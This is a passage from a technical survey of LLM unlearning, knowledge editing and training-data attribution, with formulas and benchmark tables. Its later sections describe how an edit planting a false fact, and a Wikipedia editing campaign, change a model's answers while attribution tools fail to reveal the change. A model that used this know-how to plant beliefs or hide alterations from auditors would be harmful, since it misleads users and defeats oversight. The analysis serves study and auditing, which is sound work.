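where *h*_θ(*x*) is the vector at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*x*) is the same vector in the original model, and α sets the balance between the two terms. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, *u* is a random vector of length one that the program fixes in advance, and *c* sets how long the target vector is. The first term pulls the vectors for all forget-set text towards this one random target. The second holds the vectors for other text in place.

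*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. An early version, CUT, used a direction computed as the difference between the model's vectors for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, CUT lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors. These did only slightly better than guessing, which is some evidence that CUT did more than block the answer at the output.

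A model that had never read these papers would still process a biology text as a biology text. Nothing in its training would lead it to map all such texts to the same arbitrary vector, as RMU does. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes replacing RMU's random target with a direction associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous material, and they also scored higher on a truthfulness test. Leaving some biology papers out of training would hardly have had that effect, so the result of unlearning depends on the developer's choice of target as well as on the data to be forgotten.

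RMU's forget set is also less closely tied to the sources of the model's knowledge. Li and colleagues collected research papers they had used to write the biology questions, and crawled GitHub for pages on computer security. These texts represent a topic but don't identify the documents from which the model learned it, so no specific retrained model can serve as the target.

### How unlikely the answers should become

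Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured the likelihood that a retrained model assigns to answers left out of its training data. On TOFU, the log-likelihoods varied widely, because some answers are easy to guess from the question and from what the model learned about other authors, while others contain details that can't be inferred from either. Pushing the likelihood of every answer down therefore takes it below the retrained model's level, and the gap is largest for the answers that were easiest to guess.

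One question is which book by the invented writer Edward Patrick Sullivan most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The correct answer is "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle". The retrained model repeats most of the question's wording and then names "The X-Ray of Shadows", a book that doesn't exist even in the invented data. Lu and colleagues also scored these responses, along with a collapsed model's "keen keen keen", by how likely the original model would be to write them. The gibberish was the least likely, so an objective that rewards only low likelihood would score it higher than the retrained model's sentence. The comparison is a little indirect, because gradient ascent scores only the correct answer, not what the model writes instead.

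The main results use ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the response in the same order. A score of 1 means all of it does. The forget set was 10% of the TOFU questions.

| | Llama2-7B, forget set | Llama2-7B, retain set | Qwen3-8B, forget set | Qwen3-8B, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.808 |
| Retrained model | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.375 | 0.827 |
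| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.640 | 0.637 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.191 | 0.754 |

The right score on the forget set is about 0.38 rather than zero, because a model can share much of the correct answer's wording without knowing the fact. Gradient ascent pushed the score too low on both models and also destroyed the answers they were meant to retain. NPO pushed it too low on Llama2 and left it far too high on Qwen3. Lu and colleagues were promoting their own method, which trains the model until a classifier no longer attributes its answers to the forgotten data, so their comparison may not show NPO at its best. Still, NPO missed in opposite directions on the two models, which is consistent with its formula not including the retrained model.

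The raw probabilities differ even more. In a separate TOFU experiment, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) found that a retrained Llama-2-7B gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.148, while the model unlearned with gradient ascent gave them less than 10⁻³⁵.

Training a model to say "I don't know" also fails to match a model retrained without the data, which would usually make something up. Lu and colleagues point out that a refusal also reveals whose data someone asked to remove. However, a model can match the retrained one perfectly and still give false answers that no document supports, so a user who wants to know what to believe is better off with a refusal than with an invented book title.

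### What the model still recognises

If unlearning had worked, the model would treat forgotten authors like any others absent from its training data. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, tested this by splitting TOFU into target data, retained data and data held out of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral v0.1 on the target and retained data, then unlearned the target data with NPO or with gradient ascent plus a retain loss.

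Before unlearning, the models' internal vectors for the three groups overlapped. Afterwards, the vectors for the target data were far from those for the other two groups. Of the four combinations of model and method, the one with the sharpest separation reproduced the least of the target data's answers, and the one with the weakest separation reproduced the most. Four cases are too few to establish a relationship, and the plots reduce long vectors to two dimensions, but the pattern is the opposite of what a retrained model should show.

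Ren and colleagues then combined ordinary questions with questions about the target data. One prompt asked where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote an invented book called *Watermelon on the Moon*. The unlearned models answered the ordinary questions well on their own, but did worse on them when a target question followed. The forgotten material seems to act as a signal to stop answering that affects everything else in the prompt.

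Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and NPO suppress the target data instead of removing it. The evidence that the models recognize this data is good, but recognition alone doesn't show that the answers are still in the weights. A model could lose the title of a book and still react to its author's name. The separation does show that unlearning has added information to the weights about which authors somebody wanted removed. A detector might pick up this faint trace of the change, but the trace doesn't show who asked for the removal or why.

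### Facts that many documents state

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the answers can survive. Its experiments used small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, each giving details such as a birthday, university and employer. For one group of people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies, reworded but with the same details. The models also learned to answer questions about half of the people. By the end of training, they could answer about 80% of questions about the other half, whether or not those people had extra biographies.

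Krishnan and colleagues then used gradient ascent on questions about one detail at a time. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both the frequently and the rarely described people. When the model was given the beginning of a biography to continue, accuracy dropped about 20 points further for the rarely described people than for the others. In both groups, the model could still complete some biographies with facts it no longer gave in answer to a question, and the difference between the two tests was greater in larger models. Training the models to say "I don't know" had even less effect on how they completed biographies, and their accuracy on that test never fell below 98%.

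For real facts, the researchers used OLMo-7B. They counted how often a subject and its object occur within 200 tokens of each other in the model's training text, and grouped the facts by this count. "France" and "Paris" occur together about 18.4 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" 44,341 times.

| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
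| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |

Researchers had models unlearn up to 100 facts from one group at a time, using gradient ascent, refusal training and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not compare the model with its version before unlearning. For the same loss of general ability, the models forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. Even when a model no longer gave a frequent fact as an answer, it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version of the question.

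These counts include pages that mention both names without stating the fact. Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways, and may be easier to infer from related facts. The invented biographies avoid this problem fairly well, because the researchers assigned the details at random and chose which people to repeat.

In the biography experiment, Krishnan and colleagues used questions for unlearning that had never been in the training data, and they left the biographies out of the forget set. Under the strict definition, there was nothing to remove, and retraining without the forget set would have produced the original model. The experiment therefore tests the removal of facts. If it were judged as a test of removing the influence of documents, the correct result would be for the fact to survive.

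### Editing as a way to unlearn

Knowledge editing is a natural alternative to unlearning objectives because it is more targeted. But an edit needs a new object for the fact, and a request to forget doesn't supply one. Hossain and Kagal tried three replacements for the answers in the TOFU forget set: the word "dummy", a plausible but incorrect answer, and a reply that avoids the question. They tested these with ROME, with IKE, which puts examples in the prompt, and with WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory.

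Two combinations passed the test of similarity to the retrained model. ROME with "dummy" reached a *p*-value of 0.121, but its general performance score was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the retrained model. With incorrect answers, the ROME-edited model produced no output for many questions. This fits ROME's poor record with long series of edits, as the forget set required 400. IKE with incorrect answers did better, with a *p*-value of 0.249 and a performance score of 0.473. None of the standard unlearning methods tested passed, though NPO was not among them. WISE preserved general performance, but the model kept giving the original answers because WISE did not apply its edits during text generation.

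IKE passes a standard test of forgetting even though, like other in-context editing methods, it leaves the old facts in the weights. A method can therefore pass the test without removing anything. Using an incorrect answer as the replacement adds another problem, because the model is then supposed to assert something that nobody believes and no source states.

Tests have recovered facts that editing or unlearning had supposedly removed. Hossain and Kagal cite earlier work that recovered facts after edits with ROME and MEMIT. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, September 2026) reports recovering the original answer within five guesses in 74.5% of cases, across five models and six editing and unlearning methods. Those methods change a small, localized part of the weights, so the figure doesn't apply to gradient ascent or NPO.

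### Documents requested, answers changed

Most real facts appear in more than one source, so a model that never saw a particular document could still have learned its facts elsewhere. TOFU hides this difference between documents and facts because it uses fictitious authors who are described nowhere else. A model that never saw the pages about one of these authors could not know the facts on them.

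Take again the newspaper that wants its article on Merz's election removed. Suppose the retain set contains another paper's article with the same sentence, and let *p* be the probability the model gives to "Merz" at the end of it. Gradient ascent adds log *p* to the loss, and a retain loss with weight λ subtracts λ log *p*. The total is

$$(1-\lambda)\log p$$

Minimising this loss drives *p* towards 0 if λ is less than 1 and towards 1 if λ is more than 1. If λ is exactly 1, the two articles cancel out and *p* doesn't change. NPO is gentler, and with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, *p* settles at a third of its original value. In this calculation *p* depends on λ, which the developer chose for other reasons, whereas in the retrained model it would depend on the thousands of articles that remain.

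The model's answer is also a poor guide to whether the newspaper got what it asked for. If the model stops naming Merz, it has forgotten too much, but if it still names him, either the article's influence is gone or the unlearning failed. Telling which requires evidence about the training process.

Someone who wants a false claim about herself removed cares about the model's answer. If other websites copied the claim, unlearning the page she named may not change that answer. She would have to find every document that states the claim or lets a reader deduce it, or ask the developer to change the answer directly. A change record for her request should therefore list both the documents she named and the claim she wanted removed.

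## Tracing a fact to the documents that taught it

Someone who wants to remove a false claim from a language model first has to find the documents behind it, a search called source tracing. A user checking whether an answer is true needs an entailing document, one that states or implies the answer. To learn why the model gives that answer, a developer needs the influential documents, which made the model more likely to give it. Both kinds are difficult to find, even for an unedited model.

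### The effect of one document

The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it and compare the answers. Doing this for each of several hundred million documents would take too much compute, so most methods estimate the result from one trained model, using influence functions from statistics. These start with a smaller change than removing a document. They estimate how the model's loss on a query *q* would have changed if one document *d* had counted slightly more in training. A query is a prompt together with an answer, such as "The chancellor of Germany is" and "Friedrich Merz". Its loss, *L*(*q*), is the negative log-probability of the answer, so a lower loss means a more likely answer.

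Let *J*(θ) be the average loss over all the training documents when the model has weights θ. Giving document *d* a small extra weight ε changes the trained weights to

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(d,\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇*J*(θ_ε) + ε∇*L*(*d*, θ_ε) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

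$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(d) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. It describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. The chain rule then gives the effect on the query:

$$\frac{dL(q)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(q)^T\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

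A negative result means more weight on *d* makes the answer more likely. Many papers drop the minus sign so that helpful documents get high scores. Removing *d* from a set of *n* training documents corresponds to setting ε to −1/*n*.

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum of the training loss. The standard result also assumes that the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one. Neither assumption holds for large language models, so researchers have to test how well the formula works on them.

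A model with two weights shows how the Hessian changes the scores. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1), and *H* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Document A has the gradient (3, 0) and document B has (1, 2). A plain dot product with the query's gradient gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 4. When the product includes *H*⁻¹, A scores 1.5 and B scores 2.5. The first weight has high curvature because the rest of the training data constrains it, so one document can hardly change it. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler.

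### The first tests

To test a tracing method, researchers need facts whose sources they already know. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues created the first benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They found facts that a pretrained model, mT5, got wrong and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences stating those facts until it got them right. They then checked whether tracing methods could identify those sentences.

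Each method's score was its mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 for a query if the first document in its ranking states the fact, 0.5 if the second document is the first to state it, and so on, and these values are averaged over all queries. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

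BM25 still scored highest, at 0.78. TracIn, which sums the dot products of gradients at several points in training, scored at most 0.62. The test also favored TracIn, because TracIn only had to rank a small set of candidates that always included the right sentences.

TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88 on invented facts, with several spellings of each name to make keyword matching harder. Akyürek and colleagues partly attribute the difference to saturation. When a model already gives an answer confidently, the gradient for that answer is close to zero, so a sentence that states the answer seems to have no influence. Invented facts avoid this problem at the start of fine-tuning because the model can't know them yet.

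A year later, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether the benchmark measured the right thing. The TRAK method treats the trained model as approximately linear in its weights, so it can use a formula, known for a much simpler model, for the effect of removing a training example. It also compresses the gradients at random and averages over several trained models. TRAK scored 0.42 on the benchmark, again far below BM25. Park and colleagues then removed the sentences each method ranked highest, fine-tuned the model again, and asked it the same questions.

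Removing TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the sentences that the benchmark labelled as stating the facts. The retrained models could still answer most of the questions after losing every labelled sentence. Some labels may have been wrong, and mT5 may have partly learned some of the answers in pretraining, which included all of Wikipedia. Park and colleagues also suggest that models combine facts. For example, a model can learn that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one sentence placing it in Giza and another placing Giza in Egypt.

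### Searching an entire training set

These experiments traced facts to fine-tuning data, but a language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a full pretraining set. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, turns the gradient of each passage or query *z* into a shorter vector:

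$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(d,q) = \frac{G(d)\cdot G(q)}{\|G(d)\|\,\|G(q)\|}$$

The first step divides each entry of the gradient by √*V*, the typical size of that entry during training, so that a few weights with large gradients don't dominate. The optimiser, which sets the size of each training update, has already estimated *V*.

Next, *P* randomly projects the gradient onto 65,536 dimensions, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Without this step, the gradient for one passage would take 32 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Even the compressed index for C4 takes 87 terabytes. TrackStar computes it once and can reuse it for any query.

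*R*, an average of products of gradients, stands in for the Hessian. Applying *R*^(−1/2) to the gradients of both the passage and the query puts *R*⁻¹ between them, as in the influence formula. TrackStar estimates *R* from a mix of training passages and test queries. The queries share templates such as "is located in the following country:", and without this mix the search tends to return passages that resemble the template but are unrelated to the fact.

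Finally, TrackStar divides each vector by its length. In the two-weight example, a page that repeats document A four times has the gradient (12, 0) and a corrected score of 6, above B's 2.5. After normalisation, the repetitive page scores 0.71 and B scores 0.86. This step made the largest difference in practice, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266 in a version of TrackStar without the other corrections.

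Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested the method on 5,415 facts, first with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates and then with all of C4. To measure a retrieved text's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The last column of the table shows the average rise over the ten highest-ranked texts. Gecko is a model that compares texts by meaning.

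| Candidates and method | Mean reciprocal rank | Entailing text in top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 points |
| Wikipedia, Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 points |
| Wikipedia, TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 points |
| Wikipedia, labelled entailing sentences | – | – | 0.52 points |
| C4, BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| C4, Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
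| C4, TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar chose had a much larger effect on the model, larger even than that of the labelled sentences. Still, finding an entailing passage among 365 million for about half of the facts is a considerable achievement for a method that compares only gradients. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ran TRAK on the Wikipedia sentences, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.001, although it had scored 0.401 with only 300 wrong candidates per fact. Success on a small set of candidates is therefore poor evidence that a method can search a whole training set.

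The figures for C4 are approximate because another model classified whether each passage entailed the fact. In a manual check of 100 passages from each category, 13% of those the model had marked as entailing the fact did not entail it, and 11% of those it had rejected did.

The last column also needs careful interpretation. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the query's gradient in the finished model, so a training step on such a passage will usually raise the answer's probability. The test measures what a text would teach the model now, and a passage that taught it the fact early in training might have little further effect. Park and colleagues removed documents and retrained, which gives better evidence about what the model learned from, but they did this only for the fine-tuning of a model with 300 million weights.

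### What the influential documents contain

Some of TrackStar's top results look strange at first. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of another man named Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The next is a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage is about how Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.

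These passages support priors, which are expectations about an answer that don't depend on the particular subject. A model that has learned to associate the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia can guess Addis Ababa without having learned anything about Shumye. From the Gerlaw passage, a model can learn that places often share a name with the person they honour. Other passages supply a step in an inference. For example, the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema was born in Amsterdam, according to one passage, so his native language was probably Dutch.

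For facts whose subject and object appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages entailed the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched one of the two names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts, for which the model had less direct text to learn from. The share of entailing passages also fell for facts where both names appear together in more than 10,000 passages. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest saturation may be one reason, because a model learns very common facts early and their gradients are small by the end of training.

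Some of the results are wrong. The top passage for Cadillac's origins in Detroit advertises a podcast about comics and *Happy Gilmore*. An odd passage returned by a tracing method is therefore not necessarily evidence of a subtle influence.

The passages about other people named Alemayehu are not evidence of where Shumye died. If they explain the model's answer, the model guessed correctly, but the same kind of guess would often be wrong for other people with that name. A document that entails the answer, found by keyword search, could still confirm it, but would mislead the user about why the model gave it. Even a perfect list of the documents that influenced the answer might contain nothing the user could cite.

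The difference shrinks as models improve. TrackStar ranked entailing sentences higher in larger models and at later points in training, and Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. Even in the 8-billion-weight model, however, the labelled sentences had much less effect than the text TrackStar retrieved. That model answered only 32.4% of the factual prompts in the full dataset correctly, so the gap may be considerably smaller in today's best models, though these experiments can't show whether it is.

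### Repeated facts and diluted evidence

Part of the gap may also come from errors in the tracing methods, though the benchmarks disagree about how large those errors are. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that earlier tests favoured keyword search because the queries and the sentences shared so many words. They paraphrased the text to reduce this overlap and found that no single method was consistently best across three kinds of task.

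Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one property of the data at a time to find out why the results conflict. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. Some were about made-up functions that always return the same value and whose names are new tokens. No earlier text could have taught the model these facts, so the documents stating them must be the source.

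When only one document stated each fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of those documents appeared in TRAK's top 50 results. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, largely because the function names were unique words that it could match.

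Thousands of articles say that Merz is chancellor, so a method that fails when 50 documents state the same fact will probably also struggle to trace an ordinary fact like this one.

Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its words, although only a few of them express the fact, so the rest dilute the evidence. Second, the usual training loss gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If *p* is the probability of the correct next word, then

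$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The expression in brackets on the right is the negative log-odds, another measure of how unlikely the word is. At *p* = 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. This is the saturation problem again, this time for single words. A model that has learned a fact well predicts its key word with confidence, so that word contributes almost nothing to the document's score.

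They therefore computed gradients from the log-odds and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. In one test, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents present, a simple gradient method had found 1% of the right documents before these changes. The log-odds loss alone raised this to 35%, the top ten words alone to 30%, and the two together to 100%. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

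The new loss also helped on real facts. When Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test on the 2022 benchmark, removing the documents chosen by TRAK lowered accuracy by 8% with the old score and by 40% with the new one. Choosing the top ten words made little difference on this benchmark. The 8% is far below the 34% that Park and colleagues reported for a similar test, so these figures depend a good deal on the setup. Yu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and their invented facts had one-token answers, so it is unclear how well the corrections would work in a search of an entire pretraining set.

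A model has no useful priors about invented function names, so these experiments provide little evidence about cases like Shumye's. But they do show that gradient methods can miss documents that certainly taught the model a fact. When TrackStar ranks an entailing passage low, the passage may have had little influence, or TrackStar may have missed its influence.

### Tracing from the answer back to the training data

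The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the query and the document in the influence formula gives the same score. A researcher can therefore train the model on its own answer and see which training documents it predicts differently afterwards. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called DABGO. The method trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

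A comparison of DABGO with other methods traced whole sentences written by a small GPT-2-style model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on DABGO's top ten passages changed the probability of the sentence by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for BM25's passages, 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random ones. BM25 did better than DABGO when each method chose only one passage.

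TrackStar's poor result is surprising after its success on C4. Berdoz and colleagues left out the correction based on the test queries, and they used only 25 sentences. Their measure also ignores whether a passage raises or lowers the probability, so a passage can score high without supporting the sentence.

DABGO doesn't need to store gradients for the training data, but it has to run both copies of the model over every passage for each new query. TrackStar does most of its computation once, when it builds the index. Newer methods are making such indexes smaller. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a method called LoRIF stores the gradients in a more compact form and has extended gradient-based tracing to models with 70 billion weights.

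### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models along with their training data. The tool looks for word-for-word matches between a model's response and its full training data. It doesn't measure how much each document influenced the response, a tradeoff Ai2 made so that it could search everything. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length.

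The search is fast because Ai2 sorted the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. For each token in a response, the program finds the longest match starting there by looking up where the response from that token onward would fall in the index and comparing it with the two neighbouring entries. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those that are longest and contain the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents with BM25.

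In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and showed the documents that contain them, most of which link to the original web page. A user can then judge whether the page is trustworthy, which is close to what people usually want from a citation.

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents OLMoTrace returns as causes of the response or evidence for it. A page could contain the words "Friedrich Merz is the chancellor of Germany" in a list of false rumours, and OLMoTrace would still return it. OLMoTrace would miss a page saying that the Bundestag had elected Merz to lead the government, because the wording is different. When GPT-4o rated the relevance of the results from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

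Small changes in wording can hide a source from OLMoTrace because it looks for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up a match, and OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens. It did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason for caution, but this weakness follows directly from exact matching.

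Exact matching, unlike gradients, can show whether a given string of words occurs in the training data, because the index covers all of it. If a long sentence has no match, the model did not copy it word for word, but the facts in it may still have come from training documents that worded them differently.

### Which models allow tracing

All of these methods need the training documents. The gradient methods also need the model's weights, while OLMoTrace needs only the model's output in addition to the documents. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a fact from published weights alone, and Liu and colleagues note that the training data of modern language models is often proprietary.

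Among the models in these studies, Ai2's OLMo models are the main ones with openly available training data. *Dolma* (2024) introduced an open collection of three trillion tokens and OLMo-1B, a small model trained on it. For OLMo 2, Ai2 has released the data from pretraining and the later stages of training. Google DeepMind's researchers trained their own models on C4 for the TrackStar experiments, so they also knew every passage the models had seen. By contrast, *Dolma* notes that the developers of StableLM 2, a model similar in size to OLMo-1B, did not share the composition of its training data.

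A company with a closed model could run any of these searches on its training data and show users the results. Without the company's help, a user can still search the web for a page that states the model's answer. That may be enough to check the fact, but the user can't know whether the model trained on that page.

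## What source tracing returns after a fact has been changed

A tracing method ranks all the documents it can search and lists the top ones, so it returns documents for every answer. This is a problem when someone has changed the model since training, because an edit can give the model an answer it didn't learn from any training document, and unlearning can hide the influence of documents it did learn from.

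No published study seems to have run source tracing on an edited model. The closest studies address different questions. Cao and colleagues attribute edited answers to components inside the model, which shows where an answer arises but not which training text it came from. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that detect whether an answer comes from pretraining or a later edit, but don't identify the source documents. Predictions about tracing in edited models therefore rest on how tracing and editing work, not on experiments.

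### An answer with no training document

Suppose someone uses ROME to make a model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton. The answer comes from a vector that the editing program optimised, not from a document stating the claim, and the training set may not contain any such document.

If someone removed any one page about Curie and retrained the model, it would still answer "radium", because thousands of other pages mention her discovery. If they then repeated the edit, the program would again adjust the vector until the model answered "krypton". Removing the page makes no difference before or after the edit, so the page did not influence the answer. The edit still depends on training as a whole, because the model must have learned the word "krypton", but the pages it learned the word from provide no evidence about Curie.

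A keyword search for the edited claim would probably return pages about Curie and radium, and about Ramsay and Travers discovering krypton. These pages are accurate, and anyone who reads them will see that they contradict the model. But a user who only sees them listed below the answer as reputable sources could easily mistake them for support.

The chancellor edit is harder to notice because the new answer is true. If the model finished training before May 2025, its training data will mostly name Scholz as chancellor. A web search would find reports of Merz's election, which would give the user good reason to believe the answer. But the model did not get the answer from those reports, because the editing program never read them.

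Some deliberate changes leave documents that a tracing method could find. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studies a campaign in which a small group of volunteers made 125 edits to Wikipedia. The edits measurably changed how language models behaved on the topics they addressed, and the new text is in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on articles that state a new fact also leaves documents, but an index of the original pretraining data would not include them.

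### What the influence formula measures after an edit

Another problem with gradient-based tracing is that, as Yu and colleagues note, the influence formula is a linear approximation around the trained parameters, and an edit changes the parameters to values that training did not produce.

A made-up model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the problem. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and its loss on a number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 2, the mean of the three numbers. Someone then edits the model by setting θ to 5. Training on the same numbers with different nonnegative weights could not produce this value, because their weighted average always lies between 1 and 3.

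Now suppose a query has the target value 6, so that its loss is ½(θ − 6)². The Hessian is 1, because the average training loss has the same curvature everywhere. At θ = 5, the gradient of the query's loss is −1 and the gradient for a training point is 5 − *z*. The influence formula gives

$$-\nabla L(q)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z) = -(-1)(1)(5-z) = 5-z$$

A positive score means that more weight on the point would make the answer worse.

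| Training point | Score before the edit, θ = 2 | Score after the edit, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 |

The scores before the edit are correct. More weight on 3 would pull the average up towards 6, and more weight on 1 would pull it down. After the edit, all three scores are positive, as if every training point worked against the answer.

The formula fails because its derivation assumes that the gradient of the average training loss is zero. The gradient is zero at θ = 2, but it is 3 at θ = 5. If training continued from θ = 5 with a small step on one of the points, θ would move towards that point and away from 6, and the query's loss would rise at the rate the new score gives. The new scores therefore still predict how further training would undo the edit, but they can't explain why θ is 5.

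Someone who knew about the edit could correct the calculation by adding 14 as a fourth training point to represent the edit, since the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 14 is 5. The new point's score is −9, which cancels out the other three scores and correctly marks it as the only point that helps the answer. Without a record of the edit, a tracing method can rank only the original three points.

Strange influence scores are weak evidence that a model has been edited. In principle, scores that don't add up to zero could be a sign that something other than the training data moved the parameters. But the scores of unedited language models rarely add up to zero either, because training doesn't end at a minimum of the loss. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or filtered a language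 model's data.

### Wrong answers in an unedited model

The closest measured case to an edited model is an unedited one that gives a wrong answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues took 1,592 factual prompts that their 8-billion-parameter model had answered incorrectly. They used TrackStar to search C4 for passages that influenced the model's incorrect answer, rather than the correct one.

TrackStar found a passage entailing the model's supposedly wrong answer in 28.5% of cases. Many of those answers were right, so false answers supported by a passage were rarer than that. For Ricky Gervais's occupation, the dataset expected "comedian" and the model said "actor", but he is both. For the location of Victoria Park, the dataset expected Australia and the model said the United Kingdom, and the top passage described the Victoria Park in London.

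Only 7.1% of all retrieved passages entailed the model's answer, while a much larger share partly matched the names in the prompt or the answer. For example, the model's answer for the language of the word "Présent" was English, but the dataset's answer was French. The third-ranked passage was a website notice that repeated "this entry is only available in English" several times. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues think a model's wrong answers are often guesses based on partial information of this kind.

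In an unedited model, such passages may well explain the mistake, because the model must have learned to make that guess from its training data. After the Curie edit, TrackStar might return similar results, perhaps one page about Curie and another about krypton, but they would not explain the answer. A developer could not tell from the list whether the answer was a bad guess or a planted falsehood. The lack of an entailing passage wouldn't help much either, since TrackStar found none for 71.5% of an unedited model's wrong answers.

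### Unlearning by removing attribution

With unlearning, the source documents exist, and the aim is for the model's answers to stop depending on them. Lu, Pan and colleagues turn this aim into a training method called DareU. They imagine several data owners who each contribute a dataset, some of whom later ask for their data's removal. An attribution function, DA(*i*, *y*), gives a score from 0 to 1 for how far owner *i*'s data influenced a response *y*. The method tries to minimise

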